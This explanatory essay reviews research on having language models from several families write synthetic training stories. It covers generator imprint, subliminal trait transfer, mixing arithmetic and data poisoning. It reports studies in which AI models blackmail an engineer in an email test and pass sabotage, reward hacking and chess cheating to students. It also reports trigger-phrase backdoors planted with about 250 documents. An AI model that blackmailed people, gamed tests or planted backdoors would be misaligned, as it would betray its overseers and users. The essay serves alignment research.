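# Using Several Model Families to Write Training Stories About AI

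## Why the author of a training story matters

A training story is a short piece of fiction that one language model writes to train another. Typically, an AI system in the story faces a difficult situation, such as an order to shut down or a chance to cheat, and handles it well. Developers hope that a model trained on thousands of these stories will behave more like the AI characters in them. They have models write the stories because they want far more than they could easily commission from people.

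The model that writes the stories is the generator, and the model that trains on them is the student. The generator works from a story brief, a prompt that sets out the scenario, the characters and the conduct wanted. The brief is usually based on a specification, the developer's written statement of how its AI should behave. Every brief leaves some choices to the generator, such as the hero's name, the rhythm of the sentences and how much the AI in the story minds being switched off. The generator's imprint is whatever the student picks up from the generator beyond what the brief asked for.

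If one model writes every story, the student gets that model's full imprint. The proposed remedy is to divide the writing among models from different families. A family is the set of models from one developer that share a line of training, such as Llama, Qwen or Claude.

### How stories enter training

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by training on hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Midtraining continues this on a smaller amount of higher-quality text. The result is a base model, which can continue any document but has no settled character. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using sample conversations and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good responses.

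A developer can mix the stories into the other pretraining or midtraining data. A developer can also train a finished base model on the stories as plain text, before training it on conversations. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this second method synthetic document fine-tuning.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text changes behaviour, using models of 6.9 billion parameters. About 1% of the training text consisted of synthetic documents about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations. Some were science fiction and others imitated news articles or textbook chapters, and six different generators produced them. The researchers gave each base model thousands of scenarios with one good and one bad option. The model picked the bad option 45% of the time without the added documents and 9% of the time with them. Filtering text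 about AI out of the training data lowered the rate only from 45% to 31%. The greater effect of adding good examples is a large part of why developers now write them.

### Anthropic's stories

Anthropic turned to fiction because of a test in which an AI agent reads company email and learns that an employee who is about to wipe the agent is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which summarizes the work that followed.

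*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, attributes the blackmail to a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. Kutasov and colleagues argue that in a scenario with tools and email, the model fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic plot, many of which probably came from science fiction. This explanation fits well with the results of a related sabotage test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

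If the problem is how a base model predicts AIs will behave, stories are an obvious way to change those predictions. The team trained a base model on 14 million tokens of openly fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's specification, and then gave it generic chat training. A comparison model got only the chat training. The stories did not target blackmail or the other misbehavior the tests were designed to elicit, but the model trained on them misbehaved significantly less often in those tests.

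A later set held about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens. Many involved nothing more dramatic than a hard conversation, and the narration focused on the character's inner life, such as setting a boundary, managing self-criticism or staying calm. A sample chat shows only what an assistant says, but a narrator can also explain why. The team mixed these stories with documents about the constitution, such as mock blog posts and podcast transcripts. The mixture cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

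Training on a large corpus that combined documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A corpus of over 300 million tokens, in which fiction was only one part, reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%, so the documents clearly account for much of the reduction. Kutasov and colleagues are also unsure what made the stories effective, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work equally well.

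Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but stories alone don't explain that result either. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also trained on scenarios that closely resembled the test, and later models had better chat data and more varied reinforcement learning.

Claude did not write all of this text. For the first set of stories, the appendix to the technical account gives the prompt, which contains the specification, a statement that Anthropic asked Claude for fiction about superintelligent AI, and the title of a story "that Claude has written". A base model, not yet tuned into an assistant, then writes the story. The team does not name that base model or identify the writer of the 12,000 later stories. The authorship is clear only for the constitution documents. Claude planned the types of document and drafted the texts, and a fresh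 instance of Claude rewrote them.

According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, Claude uses the constitution to construct many kinds of synthetic training data, so it is a fair guess that a Claude model also wrote the stories Kutasov and colleagues used. They report no run in which another developer's model wrote from the same briefs, so their results cannot show how much the student's improvement or its other habits depended on the author.

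### Four layers of imprint

An author's influence is most visible in wording and tone. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a prompt for each of 10,272 human-written short stories and had Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Kimi write their own versions. They trained classifiers to identify the source of a story. A classifier using the raw text was right 99.8% of the time, and one using little more than word frequencies was right 99.5%. A student model trained to predict one generator's stories therefore has a very consistent style to learn.

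Models reuse names, plots and settings as well as wording. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story 20,000 times in all, with no further instructions. Just over half of the stories included a lighthouse. The most common name varied by model. It was Elias for Gemini, Mara for GPT, and Elara for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Plots also varied in the stories that Russell and colleagues collected. Gossip drove the plot in 64% of GPT's stories, compared with 44–55% for the other sources, and events escalated least in Claude's.

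Anthropic has evidently run into this layer, because its prompt for drafting constitution documents forbids a list of names that includes Chen, Sarah and Emily. Such bans have limited success. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) compared ways of reducing repeated names across 20 models and 44,782 stories. Banning a model's usual names led it to repeat new ones instead, and the share of names borne by real people fell by more than half.

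Values and the way AI characters see themselves are harder to spot. If a brief asks for an AI that accepts being shut down, one generator might write a character that is serene about it and another a character that grieves first, and both would fit the brief. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) gives a small example of self-image from *Sydney Telling Fables*, a collection of animal fables by language models. It reports that when a fable contains an octopus, the AI tends to cast itself as the octopus, sometimes under the name Loom.

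A student model can absorb an attitude that no character voices. For one experiment in *Story Imprinting* (2026), the researchers produced stories about a human helper who always gives good advice on spreadsheets but whose body language suggests distaste, with fingers pausing over the keys and the air seeming to thicken. After training on these stories, the student chose spreadsheet tasks less often. Because the researchers planted the distaste on purpose, the experiment shows that stories can transmit an unvoiced attitude, but not that generators pass on their own preferences this way unprompted.

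The last layer consists of statistical patterns with no readable meaning. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed a model to prefer owls and then had it write nothing but lists of numbers. A second model that trained on the lists named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. This effect, which they call subliminal learning, occurred only when the two models had the same or closely matched base models.

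Such a pattern is a model-specific signal, meaning it shifts a student towards a trait only if the student's weights are closely related to the generator's. Any language model can learn from word choice, imagery and moral stance, which are shared-meaning signals. When Claude writes for a student built on Claude's base model, the student can learn from both kinds of signal.

### The case for mixing, and its weak points

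Mixing generators helps because it averages their habits. Suppose the first generator writes a share w₁ of the corpus and shows some habit at rate r₁, the second writes a share w₂ and shows it at rate r₂, and so on. The habit then appears in the student's training data at the rate w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … A habit that only one generator has appears at its original rate times that generator's share. Opposite habits, such as writing tidy endings and writing loose ones, partly cancel. Whatever all the generators have in common stays at full strength, and ideally that is the conduct in the brief.

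Hamilton and Mimno found that GPT-5.4-Mini used the name Mara 10,718 times per million words, while the other three models hardly used it. An equal mixture of the four would lower the rate to about 2,700. This would dilute the overuse more than cancel it, since contemporary novels use the name about 4 times per million words. The mixture would also introduce the name Elias at about 3,100 times per million words.

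The benefit of mixing is less clear for the lighthouse, which would appear at a rate of about 4,000 per million in the mixture. That is an improvement for a developer who would otherwise have used only Claude Haiku 4.5 (9,012), but triple the rate for one who would have used only GPT-5.4-Mini (1,328). These counts come from bare requests for a story. A detailed brief about an AI in a hospital would presumably leave less room for lighthouses, but the same arithmetic applies to any habit.

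Averages also measure only how often a student sees a habit, not how firmly it learns it. In another experiment from *Story Imprinting*, 100 out of 6,000 stories showed a helper who starts giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The student then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who insulted it, against 0.9% for a model trained only on harmless stories. The other 5,900 stories did little to prevent this, probably because none of them contained an insult, so none showed a helper who stays kind after one. Dilution seems to protect a student only where the other generators write about the same situation and handle it differently. A student could therefore learn a bad response to a rare situation from a small share of the corpus.

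Some traits also pass between families, whatever the mixture. Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote those sabotage stories, and the student was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A developer who has another company's model write a quarter of the stories may therefore get some of that model's values along with the fresh names, and will usually know less about those values than about its own model's. An outside generator looks much safer when the concern is model-specific signals, but one unrelated generator might work as well as several.

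The generators may also be too similar for averaging across them to help much. When Russell and colleagues set style aside and compared stories by plot, character and structure, the five models clustered together, away from the human authors. Even the two models furthest apart were slightly closer to each other than any model was to the humans. Narrators in the models' stories spelled out the theme 77% of the time, against 52% in the human ones, and mixing the models' stories would not remove this habit. If the models also share a picture of what an AI is like, the mixed corpus will repeat it in slightly different styles.

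Generators that really differ pose the opposite problem, because their stories may contradict one another. Two generators can interpret the same specification differently, so that in one story the AI refuses a dubious order and in another it complies and files an objection. A student trained on both could end up with a vaguer idea of good conduct than either generator would have given it alone. Nobody in the work described here measured this directly, but close agreement with the specification seems to matter. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote sample answers to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

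The same team wanted variety in other respects. In its instructions for synthetic documents, it asked for many formats and tones, including documents critical of the constitution, but ruled out any example of Claude acting against it. On this view, a good corpus varies in almost everything except the conduct it portrays, and using a second model family adds variation in that conduct as well.

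## Which traits pass between different base models

Whether it helps to use a generator from another family depends on whether the trait passes through a signal specific to one model or through meaning that different models share. Much of the evidence comes from training on simpler data than stories, mostly lists of numbers. These lists hold so little meaning that any trait they transmit is probably not carried by meaning.

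### Owls in lists of numbers

For the owl experiment in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) to give the generator its preference for owls. They threw out every list that broke a strict format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the owl prompt.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) explains that the 12% figure came from a second student, whose generator had no favourite, so training on numbers alone cannot account for the first student's 60%. The effect also appeared with favourite trees, and when computer code or worked maths problems replaced the number lists. A generator that gave harmful answers also passed on that tendency through numbers, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as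 666.

Cloud and colleagues thought the lists held no readable trace of the trait, for two reasons. Neither they nor language models told to look for the trait could reliably find it. The lists also failed to pass on the trait when the student had a different base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano passed a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Most pairings of different GPT models failed as well. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights.

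In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complicated than a favourite animal, always using a generator and student from the same base model. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in strings of words and had it answer 11,000 everyday requests unrelated to counting or spelling. A student trained on those answers improved from 27% to 60% on letter counting. In another test, they made a generator cheat at a chess game it could not win fairly. A student trained only on this generator's number lists tried to cheat in 58% of its games, compared with 11% for the original model.

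These results depended heavily on the training settings, and the students always did worse than their generators. They still give a developer whose own model writes the stories more reason to be careful, because a model can evidently pass on skills and bad habits through the data it generates. The letter-counting result is the most relevant to stories, since the students learned the skill from ordinary prose.

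### What shared weights guarantee

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why the base model matters. The simplest version measures the mismatch between two models' outputs by squared error. Suppose a generator and a student start from the same weights, and some extra training then moves the generator's weights by a small amount Δ_G. On any input, the generator's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ_G, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step to close that gap, its own weights move by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_G, where η is the size of the step. Multiplying the two movements together gives

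Δ_G · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_G‖² ≥ 0

The left side is positive when the two movements point partly in the same direction. The right side is a square, so it cannot be negative. The student therefore moves towards the generator, or at worst sideways, whatever text it trains on. If the generator's extra training gave it a preference for owls, training on numbers it generates moves the student towards the weights that produce that preference.

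The square appears only because both models have the same J, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) traces the guarantee to this fact. Two models with different weights have different Js, and the product of two different Js can push the student in either direction.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies only to the student's first step, because later steps start from weights that the two models no longer share. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) measured those later steps in a toy case. A small network learned to read handwritten digits, and students with the same starting weights copied only some spare outputs that had nothing to do with digits. About 78% of the students' steps leaned slightly towards better digit reading. The alignment averaged about 0.008 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means unrelated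 directions. This slight pull added up over many steps, and the students read 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

The theorem shows that shared weights are enough to produce a pull, but it does not rule out a pull between unrelated models.

### From a prompt to a habit

The theorem does not explain how a list of numbers can carry something as specific as a love of cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on activations, the internal values a model computes as it reads. Adding a fixed list of values, called a steering vector, to the activations can shift a model's behaviour towards a trait.

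The researchers recorded the generator's activations with the prompt "You love cats" and with a neutral prompt, and took the average difference as the generator's vector. They then trained a student on numbers the generator wrote under the cat prompt, and took the average difference between the student's activations and the original model's as the student's vector. The student's vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the generator's. A student trained on numbers written under a neutral prompt showed almost no such alignment.

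They then tested whether the vectors caused the behaviour:

- When they removed the vector from the generator's activations but left the cat prompt in place, its numbers lost nearly all their effect on students.
- When they added the vector and left out the prompt, the numbers did transmit the preference.
- Adding the student's vector to an untrained model made it favour cats, and cancelling the vector in the trained student removed more than half of its preference.

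On this account, a vector for cats makes a model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it writes, because of accidental features of that model's weights. Filtering removes the talk of cats but not the changes to the numbers. A student with the same weights can predict the numbers better by adopting the vector, and it then acquires the love of cats too. This doesn't work for a student with different weights, because its own cat vector affects different numbers and so doesn't improve its predictions.

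Blank and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They built vectors for four animals and six emotions in each model, then measured how much the vectors helped each model predict text that either model had written under the matching prompts. The vectors helped most reliably with a model's own text. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers and had no effect on how well it predicted Qwen's ordinary prose. The prose result is odd because the prose was unfiltered, and a vector for an emotion should make emotional writing more predictable whoever wrote it. The test may be poor at detecting shared meaning.

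Clearer evidence comes from experiments in which Blank and colleagues trained students on numbers from a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats, then asked the students about animals. The table shows how often they answered "cat."

| Student | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (same model) | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
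| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.5% | 1.7% |

The other Qwen models in the table belong to the same family as the generator but were pretrained separately, and the numbers affected them no more than they affected OLMo. The result was quite different for two assistants built on the same base model. A vector from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct helped that model predict prose from OLMo-3-7B-Think almost as much as it helped with the model's own prose. A shared developer or brand name is therefore a poor guide to whether a model-specific signal will pass between two models.

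The vector account does not explain every result. Blank and colleagues found that traits with a weak vector, such as a love of frogs or rabbits, did not pass to students. Later work with better-tuned training transferred both preferences in the same Qwen model, so vector strength may determine how easily a trait passes more than whether it can.

### Does the effect depend on a training shortcut?

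Most of these students were trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that takes little compute because it freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them. The rank of the correction is the number of independent directions in which it can change each block of weights. Developers who pretrain on stories update all the weights, so it matters a good deal whether subliminal learning needs LoRA.

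Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. In their tests, the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning did not change animal preferences in any of three models.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this comparison in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a much higher rate, which sets the size of each training step. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a generator that favored cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat 87% of the time,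 compared with only 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

The number of different lists also mattered. With 500,000 different lists, students at every rank tested and a fully fine-tuned student acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small set did not have the same effect. After 40 passes over 10,000 lists, higher-rank students still showed less of the preference than students trained for two passes over 26,000. Feng and colleagues suggest that a flexible student can memorize a small set list by list, but that as the set grows, it becomes simpler to learn the generator's overall tendency, which includes the preference.

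*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports subliminal learning after training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI. This seems to settle the dispute. LoRA makes subliminal learning easier to produce from little data, but full training can produce it too.

This is a problem for developers who want to pretrain on their own model's stories, because pretraining supplies a great deal of varied text. At about 40 tokens a list, 500,000 lists are about 20 million tokens, similar to Anthropic's story sets of 14 and 30 million. The comparison is rough, because stories give a student much more to learn than number lists do, so each token could carry a weaker signal. Developers may also mix the stories with far more text from elsewhere.

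The effect may also fail to carry over from documents to conversations. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the wording around the data. They trained a Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving generator, using Qwen's usual system prompt. At the best rank, the student named the wolf 50% of the time when tested with that prompt and 13% when tested without one. Much of the preference was tied to the word "Qwen" in the prompt. A base model that reads stories as plain text sees no such prompt, so there may be less for any trait it absorbs to become tied to. This is a guess, because none of these experiments mixed a generator's text into pretraining.

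Timing may also matter. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned students from different points in Pythia's pretraining on number lists. Students from early checkpoints picked up little of the teacher's traits, but the effect rose sharply at later checkpoints. If larger models behave the same way, stories added near the end of pretraining would pass on more of the generator's hidden traits than stories mixed in from the start.

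### A weak signal between unrelated models

Tang and colleagues also found new evidence that traits can pass to students with a different base model. They paired models that differed in their random starting weights, the order or source of their pretraining data, their size or their architecture. They then counted the runs in which a student gave the generator's favourite animal a higher probability than any student in a comparison group did. Such runs were far more common than expected by chance in every kind of pairing.

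The effect was usually small between different models. When generator and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs beat the whole comparison group, and in those runs the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and data order, 19% of runs beat the comparison group, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. A few pairs of different models showed much larger effects, but in Pythia these often came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability.

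Cloud and colleagues did as few as five runs for a pairing, so they could easily have missed effects of this size. Feng and colleagues found something similar in larger models. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on a million number lists written by a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. Before training, none of Llama's 1,000 answers named the cat, and afterwards a few percent did. A Qwen student trained on the same data with the same settings named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers.

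Such a signal may cross between base models through how often the generator uses each number, since any model can learn that some numbers are common. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the lists with random draws that matched only these frequencies. The scrambled lists kept 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. However, these tests used matching generators and students, so they don't show that frequencies carry the signal to an unrelated model.

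Avoiding the generator's text does not prevent traits from passing between models. In some forms of distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that another model assigns to each possible next token. When Tang and colleagues used this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and it did not pass consistently better between copies of the same model. The probabilities can reveal the preference quite directly because they include the probability of the word "bear" at every point. A student that trains on finished stories learns only from the words the generator chose.

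### Ordinary prose crosses more easily

Number lists are an extreme case, and the results differ when the generator writes sentences. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a team at the London research programme LASR Labs had Google's Gemma 3 12B answer everyday requests with a hidden enthusiasm for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. The team removed answers that referred to the subject and trained four students on the rest: another copy of Gemma 3 12B, the smaller Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 14B and OLMo2 13B.

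All five preferences passed to the students. Before training, the students almost never named the subject as their favourite leader, place or religion, but after about 300 steps they consistently did so some of the time. Qwen and OLMo seemed about as susceptible as Gemma, which is very different from the results with numbers. Students trained on clean answers did not develop the preferences.

Some students came to prefer something related to the intended subject instead of the subject itself. Students meant to admire Stalin often preferred Lenin, the Catholic data produced a liking for Eastern Orthodoxy, and students trained on the British data were sometimes drawn to Ireland. The team did not count these near misses as successes, so its figures understate how much the students' preferences changed. The near misses also suggest that the students had picked up a theme, such as Soviet leadership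 or ancient Christianity, and then settled on a prominent example of it.

In the discussion below the study, one reader preferred to call this "subtle generalization" and reserve "subliminal learning" for effects that do not cross between models. The answers did contain hints. Text in the British set compared winter to a grey tweed cloak, and answers in the New York set repeatedly recommended public transport. When Claude Opus 4.5 read 1,000 answers from each set, with the most obvious ones removed, it correctly guessed the United Kingdom and New York. It guessed Russia for Stalin and missed Catholicism and Reagan.

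One reader pointed out that tweed is associated with Britain in the real world, so any model that has read enough can make the connection, whereas a link between cats and a particular number may exist only in one model's weights. This difference matters to a developer even if the mechanism is the same in both cases, as a defender of the original name suggested it might be. The defender's explanation, which may well be right, is that each answer nudges the student slightly, and thousands of nudges in roughly the same direction add up.

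Later evidence favours the objection. Feng and colleagues examined a similar set of Gemma's answers about Catholicism and found that about one in 200 contained words such as "grace" and "reverence". They then had Gemma write a new set and filtered it more strictly. Students trained on the new set named Catholicism about half as often. Traces of meaning therefore seem to explain a good part of the effect, though this single test doesn't show what caused the rest.

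An experiment on reward hacking, which means passing a test by cheating instead of doing the task, fits the same pattern. Researchers prompted a model to cheat, kept only its honest solutions, and trained students on them without the prompt. For every base model tried, these students cheated more than students trained on ordinary solutions. About half of the written reasoning in the data mentioned the test cases. Although the solutions were honest, the reasoning showed a preoccupation with passing tests that any student could learn from the words.

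### Traits that nobody planted

The researchers in the LASR study told Gemma what to be enthusiastic about. A developer who commissions stories gives no such instruction and would worry more about traits the generator already has. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, looked for such traits in answers to 20,000 varied requests, always using a student from another family.

Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. Conmy trained a Qwen base model on Gemma's answers after removing every exchange with any sign of negative emotion. This student still showed more distress than a similar student trained on Llama's answers, though much milder distress than Gemma. To test whether this was because the student believed it was Gemma and acted as it expected Gemma to act, Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google. The new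 student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it showed just as much distress.

Political censorship also passed between base models. A Qwen assistant that often repeats Chinese state positions answered the same requests, almost none of which concerned China. A Llama student trained on its answers then denied about 35% of the documented facts in a set of questions about politically sensitive events, up from about 1%. Removing the few answers that touched on China made little difference. Conmy notes that answers about politics in general may have caused the denials.

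Gemma 4 31B resorts to blackmail almost every time in a version of Anthropic's email test. After training on Gemma's answers, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super blackmailed in 26% of runs, up from 5%, while a Qwen base model hardly ever did. A model can pick up a serious habit from the ordinary prose of an unrelated model family, but no one can yet predict which models will pick up which habits.

Conmy does not claim to know what carried these traits. The more likely cause is something in the meaning or style of the answers that filters miss because it has no obvious connection to the trait. Model-specific signals are an unlikely cause because they are weak between unrelated models, even in data made to transmit them.

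### Which generators to choose

A developer can avoid most of the model-specific signal by choosing one generator whose base model is unrelated to the student's. A second unrelated generator adds little protection of this kind. But the developer needs to check which weights the generator descends from, and companies don't always publish this. For example, the explanation for the link between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was an informed guess by outsiders.

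A company that pretrains a new model from scratch may want its current assistant to write the stories. This can be safer than it looks. Although the two models will share a name, the results for the different sizes of Qwen suggest that little of the model-specific signal will pass between them if they have separate weights. The risk is greatest when an assistant writes stories for further training of the base model it was built on.

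Shared-meaning signals need a different remedy, and they matter more for stories. A story shows what its characters care about and how they talk about it, and a student from any family can learn from that. Switching generators only replaces one set of attitudes with another. For example, a developer that uses Gemma to avoid its own model's quirks might end up with a student that is easily distressed.

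Mixing can help here. Feng and colleagues found that adding clean answers to data of the LASR kind weakened its effect.

The topics the other generators write about also matter, as they seemed to with the sabotage stories in *Story Imprinting*. About 4% of the requests in Conmy's blackmail experiment involved role-play, and deleting them left the student's blackmail rate at 26%. When Conmy kept those requests but replaced Gemma's answers with those of a Qwen assistant that rarely blackmails, the rate fell to 9%. The censorship experiment showed a similar pattern. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from Gemma cut the student's rate of false denials from over 30% to about 5%, while adding the same questions with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%.

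In both cases, a second generator helped most by answering requests on which the first one behaved badly. If stories work the same way, a developer should give the same briefs to several generators. If one generator wrote all the shutdown stories and another wrote all the cheating stories, the student would still learn about each situation from a single generator, even though the corpus as a whole would look mixed.

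## How many generators, and in what shares

A developer who gives the same briefs to several generators has to decide how many to use and how much each should write. No study seems to have compared students trained on stories from different numbers of generators, so the best guide is a simple model of averaging, checked against experiments on code, recipes, number lists and question answering.

### A simple averaging model

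On a trait such as how much the AI in a story minds being switched off, each generator's stories will miss what the developer wants by some amount, which is that generator's bias. The bias is positive if the AI minds too much and negative if it minds too little. The developer doesn't know the biases in advance, so the model represents them as random numbers with an average of zero and equal variance. Variance here means the average squared bias.

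The biases of any two generators have a correlation, r. This is the part of the variance that all the generators share, perhaps because they trained on much the same novels and web pages. If k generators write equal shares, the variance of the whole corpus's bias, as a multiple of a single generator's, is

r + (1 − r)/k

Mixing leaves the shared part, r, unchanged and divides the rest by k. The table illustrates this with two invented values of r.

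| Generators (k) | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

The typical size of the bias falls more slowly than its variance, because variance is a squared quantity. Four generators reduce the typical size by 37% if r is 0.2, but by only 8% if r is 0.8.

The first few generators remove most of the variance that mixing can remove. Whatever the value of r, two generators remove half of it, four remove three quarters, and six remove five sixths. How much the generators differ matters more than how many there are. Two generators with a correlation of 0.2 reduce the variance to 0.6, while even a hundred with a correlation of 0.8 leave it above 0.8.

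The assumption of equal variance also matters. Suppose two generators have unrelated biases, but the second one's are typically twice as large. An equal mixture then has 1.25 times the variance of the first generator alone. Giving the second generator a share of only 20% would reduce the variance to 0.8 times the first generator's.

### Unequal shares

If the generators write different shares w₁, w₂ and so on, the same formula holds with k replaced by

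N = 1/(w₁² + w₂² + …)

The effective number of generators, N, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the squares add up to 0.52, so N is about 1.9. Using four generators in these shares therefore gives roughly as much averaging as using two in equal shares.

The largest share limits N. If one generator writes 70% of the corpus, N stays below 2.05 however many others write the rest. If it writes 50%, N stays below 4, and three other generators writing a sixth of the corpus each are enough to bring N to 3. A developer who trusts one generator most can therefore let it write half the stories without losing much of the benefit of using several.

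Other definitions of the effective number give more weight to small contributors. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) uses an entropy-based version from ecology, which gives 2.6 for the 70/10/10/10 mixture. The version with squared shares suits this purpose better because it follows directly from the variance formula.

### Students may learn each author separately

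This arithmetic describes the corpus. It predicts the student's behaviour only if the student learns a blend of its generators, and there is good reason to doubt that. If a student can tell from a story's opening which generator wrote it, it will predict the next token better from that generator's habits than from an average of all four. Russell and colleagues' classifiers identified the source of a story almost every time, so a student could learn several styles and switch between them depending on how a story opens.

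Something similar happens with harmful data. Earlier research had found that a model fine-tuned on code with deliberate security holes starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) diluted such code with ordinary helpful chat and trained GPT-4o on the mixture. The dilution seemed to work on standard test questions, where harmful answers stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.

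The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data. With this prompt, 22% of answers were harmful when 20% of the training data was insecure code, and 25% were harmful when 90% was. If the model had learned the average of its training data, the share of harmful answers would have risen about 4.5-fold. Even a model trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code gave some harmful answers under this prompt.

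A second experiment is closer to a story corpus because its good and bad examples had the same form. All were recipes, and the 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on these recipes, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

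These examples were much worse than anything a well-briefed generator is likely to write, and the cue was a topic or a format, not an author's style. They are still a reason to watch for a generator that pairs a distinctive setting with distinctive conduct. If only one generator sets stories in lighthouses, and the AIs in those stories hide things from the keepers, the student may learn to hide things from people when the setting is a lighthouse. Giving every generator the same briefs weakens such cues, but each generator's prose style is still a cue.

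On some questions, harmful answers appeared abruptly once the share of bad data passed a certain level. On others, they peaked at an intermediate share and then declined, and training more copies of the model confirmed that this was not noise. Thresholds could help or hurt a developer who mixes generators. Suppose that only one of four equal generators has a habit and shows it in every relevant story, so that the habit appears in 25% of the relevant stories overall. Mixing would keep the student from picking up the habit if the threshold were 30%, but not if it were 20%.

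### A small share can have a large effect

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data, provides the clearest evidence against relying on shares. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. They wanted to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

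With 250 of these documents the attack worked at every model size, and with 100 it did not. It worked as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of its tokens. The number of planted examples also mattered much more than their share when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger.

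By comparison, 250 stories would be about 2% of Anthropic's set of 12,000. But a trigger phrase is an extreme case, because no clean document shows the model another way to continue after it. Averaging should work much better on a habit such as tidy endings, because the other generators' stories provide thousands of counterexamples. The result applies best to habits tied to a rare cue, such as some models' habit of naming an AI octopus Loom.

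A generator's share of the stories is different from the amount it writes. A developer can cut a generator's share from 100% to 25% by replacing three quarters of its stories, or by keeping them all and commissioning three times as many from others. Under the averaging model, the two are equivalent. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that replacement is safer, at least for habits tied to a cue. Feng and colleagues give another reason to prefer it. They found that hidden traits pass more strongly when the student trains on more of a generator's data.

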